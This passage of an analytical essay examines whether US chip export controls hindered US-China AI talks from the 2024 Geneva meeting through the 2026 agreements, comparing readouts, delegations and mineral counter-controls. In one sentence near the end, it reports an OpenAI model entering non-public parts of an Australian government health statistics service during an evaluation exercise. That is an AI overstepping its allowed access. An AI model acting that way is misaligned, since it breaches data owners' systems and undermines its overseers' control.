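Wang later reduced the initiative to three principles: AI should be a force for good, it should be safe, and it should be fair. He defined fairness as every country being able to take part in developing AI on equal terms and share the benefits, with a governing institution under the UN. If governing AI includes deciding who may develop it, chip controls are a form of AI governance that one country has imposed without consulting the others. American officials defined the subject more narrowly, treating AI talks as a discussion of the technology's dangers and export controls as a separate security matter. Much of the later disagreement over the agenda comes from this difference in definition.

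In March 2024 Wang announced that China would propose a General Assembly resolution on helping countries build AI capacity. He said it was meant to promote technology sharing and narrow the "AI divide" between countries. The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus on 1 July 2024, seven weeks after the Geneva talks, with American support. Such resolutions are not binding, so the United States could support help for poorer countries without changing its export licence requirements.

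Wang claimed that access also improves safety, because dividing the industry into blocs would weaken humanity's ability to deal with risks. This is plausible for shared standards and warnings about accidents, but less so for computing power, since wider access also increases the number of developers who could build a dangerous system. The initiative contains no way to resolve this conflict between its principles.

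### Military links and Chinese export controls

The main American reply, which Sullivan and BIS had given from the start, is that China does not keep civilian and military technology apart, a policy known as military-civil fusion. Shortly before the Geneva meeting, a US official told reporters that China was rapidly deploying AI in both civilian and military sectors, often in ways that undermined American and allied security. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) quoted the remark as proof of American hostility. In *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), BIS gave the same reason for its December 2024 rule, citing advanced weapons as well as AI.

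This reply starts from the same fact as the Chinese case, that a chip able to serve any civilian purpose can also serve most military ones. In its statements on the 2023 and 2024 rules, China's Commerce Ministry accuses Washington of exaggerating the danger but proposes no way for a seller to check where a chip ends up. Beijing's argument that the controls are unnecessary is therefore weak, though it has a good argument that they harm civilians.

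China also restricts exports itself. It announced controls on gallium and germanium on 3 July 2023, and they took effect on 1 August. Chipmakers increasingly use the two metals in place of silicon in advanced chips, according to Fortune (2024), and China is the dominant producer of both. Controls on other materials followed, on dates that Global Trade Alert, a database of trade measures, records:

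| Announced | Materials | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 July 2023 | gallium, germanium | licence, for all countries |
| 20 October 2023 | graphite | licence, for all countries |
| 15 August 2024 | antimony | licence, for all countries |
| 3 December 2024 | gallium, germanium, antimony, superhard materials | in principle, no exports to the United States |

Sullivan called the first of these controls "self-defeating" because it would push other countries to find new suppliers (Czuczka, 2023, *Jake Sullivan calls China's limits on chip metals a 'self-defeating' move*). Mao had predicted in 2022 that the American controls would backfire. Each government could see that the other's controls created an incentive to find substitutes.

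The ban of December 2024 came one day after the American rule on high-bandwidth memory. China's Ministry of Commerce (2024) also prohibited exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to American military users, and ordered stricter checks on graphite. CSIS's *China Imposes Its Most Stringent Critical Minerals Export Restrictions Yet* describes this as the first time China had aimed mineral restrictions at the United States alone and used them as a direct response to technology controls. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *China's mineral export restrictions* (2025), however, treats all the controls of 2023 and 2024 as mainly a response to American chip policy. China announced its graphite controls three days after the chip rule of October 2023, which supports the institute's reading, although timing alone can't prove a motive.

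A US State Department spokesperson called China's new controls "coercive". Asked about this on 5 December, the Chinese Commerce Ministry's spokesman replied that the United States was the one using coercion, and that China was protecting its own security and meeting its non-proliferation duties (China's Ministry of Commerce, *Regular Press Conference*, 2024).

That defence weakened China's position more than open retaliation would have. A government can retaliate against export controls and still oppose them in principle. Once it justifies its own controls by national security, it accepts the American kind of reasoning and can dispute only how far Washington takes it. Mao's charge of discrimination also applies to a ban on sales to one country. When China condemned barriers in the AI supply chain in October 2023, it had already been requiring export licences for two chipmaking metals for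 eleven weeks.

In November 2025, China suspended the ban of December 2024 for one year as part of a trade truce. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem* points out that the two governments described the concession differently. The White House announced the practical removal of all the controls imposed since 2023, but the Chinese notice did not mention the older licence requirements.

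### The response to the rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, BIS announced its rule on rented computing power and sales through third countries. The next day, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it "typical economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction", the Chinese term for applying American law to conduct abroad. The Commerce Ministry had already used the first expression about the rule of December 2024, as Xinhua reported in *China firmly opposes US semiconductor export control measures* (2024), and the second had already appeared in CGTN's *China condemns new U.S. semiconductor export controls* (2024).

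Beijing's grievance has changed more since 2022 than the wording it uses. In the first week of the controls, both ministries stressed the harm to Chinese companies and warned that American ones would suffer too; AP quoted Mao saying so. By December 2024 the Commerce Ministry was also objecting to American interference in China's trade with other countries. Guo made this a main part of his complaint in 2026, which was about a rule on sales through third countries.

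Chinese officials now also accuse Washington of breaking its word. In 2022 the Commerce Ministry could appeal only to a general spirit of cooperation. In 2026 it said the new rule departed from the two presidents' "important consensus" and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The threat is more credible than it would have been in 2022, because China has since shown that it will cut off materials American industry needs.

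The ministry did not carry out the threat at the first opportunity. Its suspension of the mineral ban was due to end on 27 November 2026, but on 24 November, a week after the threat, the ministry extended it. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items* (2026) gives the new end date as 27 January 2027, so the second suspension lasts two months, compared with a year for the first.

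## What the controls did to the Geneva talks

In Geneva, Chinese officials protested American restrictions on AI, and American officials refused to bargain over them. Each government published only a few paragraphs about the meeting, so it is harder to tell whether the dispute also limited what the delegations could say about the dangers of AI.

### The briefing and the delegations

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI. Foreign Minister Wang Yi and Secretary of State Antony Blinken did not agree to hold the first formal talks until April 2024, according to Martina and Hunnicutt's Reuters report, *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*.

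Just before the meeting, senior US officials told reporters that they did not want a joint statement and ruled out joint research on advanced AI. They also said that "our technology protection policies", which include export controls and investment limits, "are not up for negotiation". Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss 'AI Risk'* has the fullest account of the briefing.

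The officials wanted to discuss the risks of advanced AI, how each country was dealing with them at home, principles of AI safety, and the role of international governance. They would not say whether AI in nuclear command was a priority. They said election interference was "not specifically on the agenda".

Tarun Chhabra, the senior director for technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American team. The White House announced that the team would include Commerce Department officials but did not name their offices. The department housed both the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which wrote the chip rules, and the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had created to test advanced models, so the officials' inclusion doesn't show that Washington expected to discuss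 chips.

Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. His delegation included officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. China's Ministry of Commerce, which had protested against the chip rules, is not on either government's list of participants, which suggests that Beijing did not expect a real negotiation over chips either. Neither list includes a defence ministry, so the delegations were also poorly equipped to discuss military AI in detail.

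### Comparing the readouts

The White House and the Chinese Foreign Ministry each published a readout, or official summary. The newsletter Geopolitechs printed the Chinese readout in Chinese and English.

| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | The two sides explained their approaches to AI safety and risk management | Both sides recognised that AI brings risks as well as opportunities |
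| Benefits | AI should help sustainable development in rich and poor countries | AI should support economic and social development |
| Complaint | "misuse of AI, including by the PRC" (People's Republic of China) | a "stern stance" on US "restrictions and pressure" in AI |
| Global rules | Build a consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | The UN should play the leading role |
| Next step | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the presidents agreed in San Francisco |

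The two governments agreed that AI is risky, but neither published a list of the risks they had discussed or a date for another meeting. Each left the other's complaint out of its readout. The Associated Press article *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) points out that the Americans did not explain what they meant by misuse. The officials' earlier briefing suggests that they meant China's military and security uses of AI.

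The English translation softens the Chinese text in two places. It translates *daya* as "pressure", but the word is closer to "suppression", the charge Beijing had been making since 2022. It also has the delegations discussing "other issues of mutual concern", where the original refers to issues of concern to each side. The Chinese wording could include a subject that only one side wanted to raise, such as the American restrictions.

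The Chinese readout does not mention chips. Keaten and Chan connected the protest to the chip controls and to Biden's order on investment. Manoj Harjani's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, treats the protest as a clear reference to export controls. Reuters had just reported that Washington was considering limits on Chinese access to American AI models, so the Chinese officials may have had more than chips in mind. But the chip controls were the main American restriction on Chinese AI, so the protest probably covered them.

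There is good evidence that the delegations did not negotiate over the controls. American officials had ruled it out, neither government reported an offer or a concession, and the next big change to the chip rules, in December 2024, tightened them.

China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) goes further, reporting without a source that the Chinese delegates tried to reverse the limits on technology transfers and proposed joint research projects. The account is plausible because American officials had ruled out both ideas in advance. But a writer could have inferred it from those refusals, so it adds little independent evidence.

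### Why the meeting produced so little

The United States did not want a joint statement from the Geneva talks, which is enough to explain why there wasn't one. Harjani wrote that both governments had set low expectations and that the meeting's value lay in the precedent. A first exchange of views can be useful to rivals even without an agreement, if each learns what worries the other.

The two governments held no second round in the eight months Biden had left, and low ambitions on the day don't explain why. On 6 June 2024, Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, was still interested in continuing the talks, according to China-US Focus. He suggested that the governments could compare how they were aligning advanced AI systems with human values. The chip dispute may have caused the low ambitions, since officials who expect a quarrel have good reason not to promise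 results.

Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at the Brookings Institution and used to work on China policy in government, blames poor preparation. In *From Geneva*, a Brookings podcast episode from July 2026, he called the talks "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared". He said the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda and the outcome.

The published record partly supports him. The American officials who led the talks specialised in technology, while Yang handled relations with the United States. Washington wanted to discuss technical risks, and Beijing also wanted to discuss the UN and American restrictions. But the Chinese delegation almost certainly understood the American position on chips, which officials had just given to the press. When Chinese officials raised the restrictions anyway, they were more likely protesting than expecting an answer. Better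 preparation could have prevented surprise on both sides, but it would not have resolved the disagreement over chips.

Hass did not claim to have attended the talks, and he did not explain how he knew what happened there. His guest on the podcast, R. David Edelman, also spoke from hearsay. A delegate's account would be much better evidence, particularly if it covered how much of the meeting the two complaints took up. China-US Focus wrote of "months of preparations" before the talks, which does not necessarily contradict Hass. Those months led up to the presidents' agreement of November 2023, and diplomats can spend months arranging a meeting without settling its purpose.

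The case against the chip controls is that they gave Beijing a reason to distrust the talks and to spend part of a short first meeting complaining about them. Harjani argued that governments cannot fully separate AI talks from the rest of their relationship, and he expected export controls to remain a sore point in later rounds. This is probably true to some degree, because distrust over chips makes officials less willing to reveal weaknesses in their own country's models.

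The readouts don't show that the dispute over chip controls crowded out discussion of AI risk. Both governments reported discussing risk and called the talks constructive. Other disputes could have had the same effect, including the American complaint about misuse and the disagreement over the UN. Disputes unrelated to technology could also stop a dialogue. In July 2024 China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control and blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. The lack of a second round is evidence against the chip controls only if something connects the two, and nothing in either readout does.

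### The nuclear statement of November 2024

The controls did not make every agreement on AI impossible, since Biden and Xi reached one six months after the Geneva talks, while the chip limits of 2023 were in force. At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. BIS issued its next major rule sixteen days later.

The United States had made this commitment for itself in 2022, and shortly before the Geneva meeting the State Department was urging China to match it. Harjani had suggested it as a priority for future talks. The statement shows that the two governments could agree on a specific AI risk while they were still in dispute over chips.

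It was also an easy agreement. Neither president had to reveal anything about a weapon or a model, accept inspections, or give up a system his country was known to have. No government wants to lose control of its own nuclear weapons, so each president could endorse the principle without trusting the other. Sharing the results of safety tests would require much more trust, and distrust over chips could still prevent it. The statement therefore shows that the controls did not block all agreement, but they may have blocked more demanding agreements.

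The presidents also made the statement themselves, outside the channel their officials had opened in Geneva. It is unclear whether the Geneva talks helped prepare it. Before the talks, American officials would not confirm that they would prioritize the nuclear question.

### The talks of 2026

In May 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a new round of talks on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met their Chinese counterparts, Vice Premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang, in New York on 20 September. Bessent proposed that each country alert the other to AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Greer said controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were excluded. Stanciuc described these controls as the issue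 Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen.

Washington had thus set much the same condition as in 2024. This time the two governments reached an agreement within a week, during Xi's state visit to the United States. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The governments established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, promised another exchange in November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text used "AI".

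The agreement left most of the difficult work for later. Neither government defined an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that neither has said publicly who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. It also cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

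The US and China also still disagreed over global rules. China had asked in Geneva for the UN to take a leading role, and it still wanted more countries to take part. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). This dispute did not prevent an agreement either.

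Preparation was not obviously much better than in 2024. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, cited a person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side as saying that time had been very tight and that the two countries would take up specific issues in November. The commentary proposed three topics, none of them chip controls: how to classify AI risks, which incidents to report and how quickly, and how to give other countries a voice. Beijing had not dropped its complaint about the controls, but people close to the talks could now plan an AI agenda without it.

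### New controls and the Shenzhen summit

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after BIS announced its rule on rented computing power. China had threatened countermeasures, but Xi still held the meeting and urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Reports that the two presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI are based on Trump's account. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) quotes him telling NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He added that they "didn't get into the definition". What he described falls well short of an agreed set of rules. On the same day, Trump said he would not allow strong regulation of the technology.

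Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries the Reuters report. If China confirms it, the agreement would extend the nuclear principle of 2024 to other major uses of force. Bessent's account does not define involvement, which could include a commander approving a machine's list of targets in a few seconds.

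It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. On 17 November EconoTimes reported that the governments had not announced a separate date for it. Bessent had said a week earlier that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so either government could count the presidents' conversation as the exchange. But on 24 November, five days after the summit, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as due that month.

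### Why 2026 is an imperfect comparison

The September 2026 agreement shows that the United States can keep chip controls off the agenda and still agree with China on a dialogue and a warning channel. The same may not have been possible in May 2024, because several other conditions had changed by 2026.

China had better legal access to American chips in 2026 than in 2024. Its companies could buy Nvidia's H200 under licence, while the best Nvidia chip designed for them two years earlier was the much weaker H20. This may have made the remaining controls easier for Beijing to accept, though Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own chips.

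Both governments also had more to lose from a breakdown. They had a tariff truce to preserve, and China had suspended some of its controls on rare earths, metals that American industry needs. Bessent and He were responsible for both issues as well as AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called their September discussion the first AI dialogue under the countries' trade consultations. The Chinese side could therefore accept the exclusion of chips in return for, for example, progress on tariffs, which the officials in Geneva had no authority to offer. The truce was still unsettled after Shenzhen. BigGo Finance reported that the presidents had agreed to maintain it, but Reuters expected them to decide its future in December.

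By 2026 AI had become more dangerous. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that concern rose in both governments after the American company Anthropic released Mythos in April, a model with an unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. In June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during a training and evaluation exercise. By then a channel for AI incidents had an obvious use. In 2024 American officials could speak only of "emerging" risks, and a shared fear was less likely to outweigh the dispute over chips.

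Any of these changes, or the seniority of the negotiators, could explain why the later talks went further. The closest thing to a test of the controls' effect came in January 2026, when the US relaxed the H200 rules. Trump and Xi agreed to new AI talks four months later. This sequence fits the view that chip controls had been an obstacle, but the November rule is evidence against it, since the presidents discussed AI three days after BIS had tightened the controls again. American officials did not offer to relax chip controls in exchange for Chinese cooperation on AI safety in either 2024 or 2026, so nobody knows what such an offer would have achieved.
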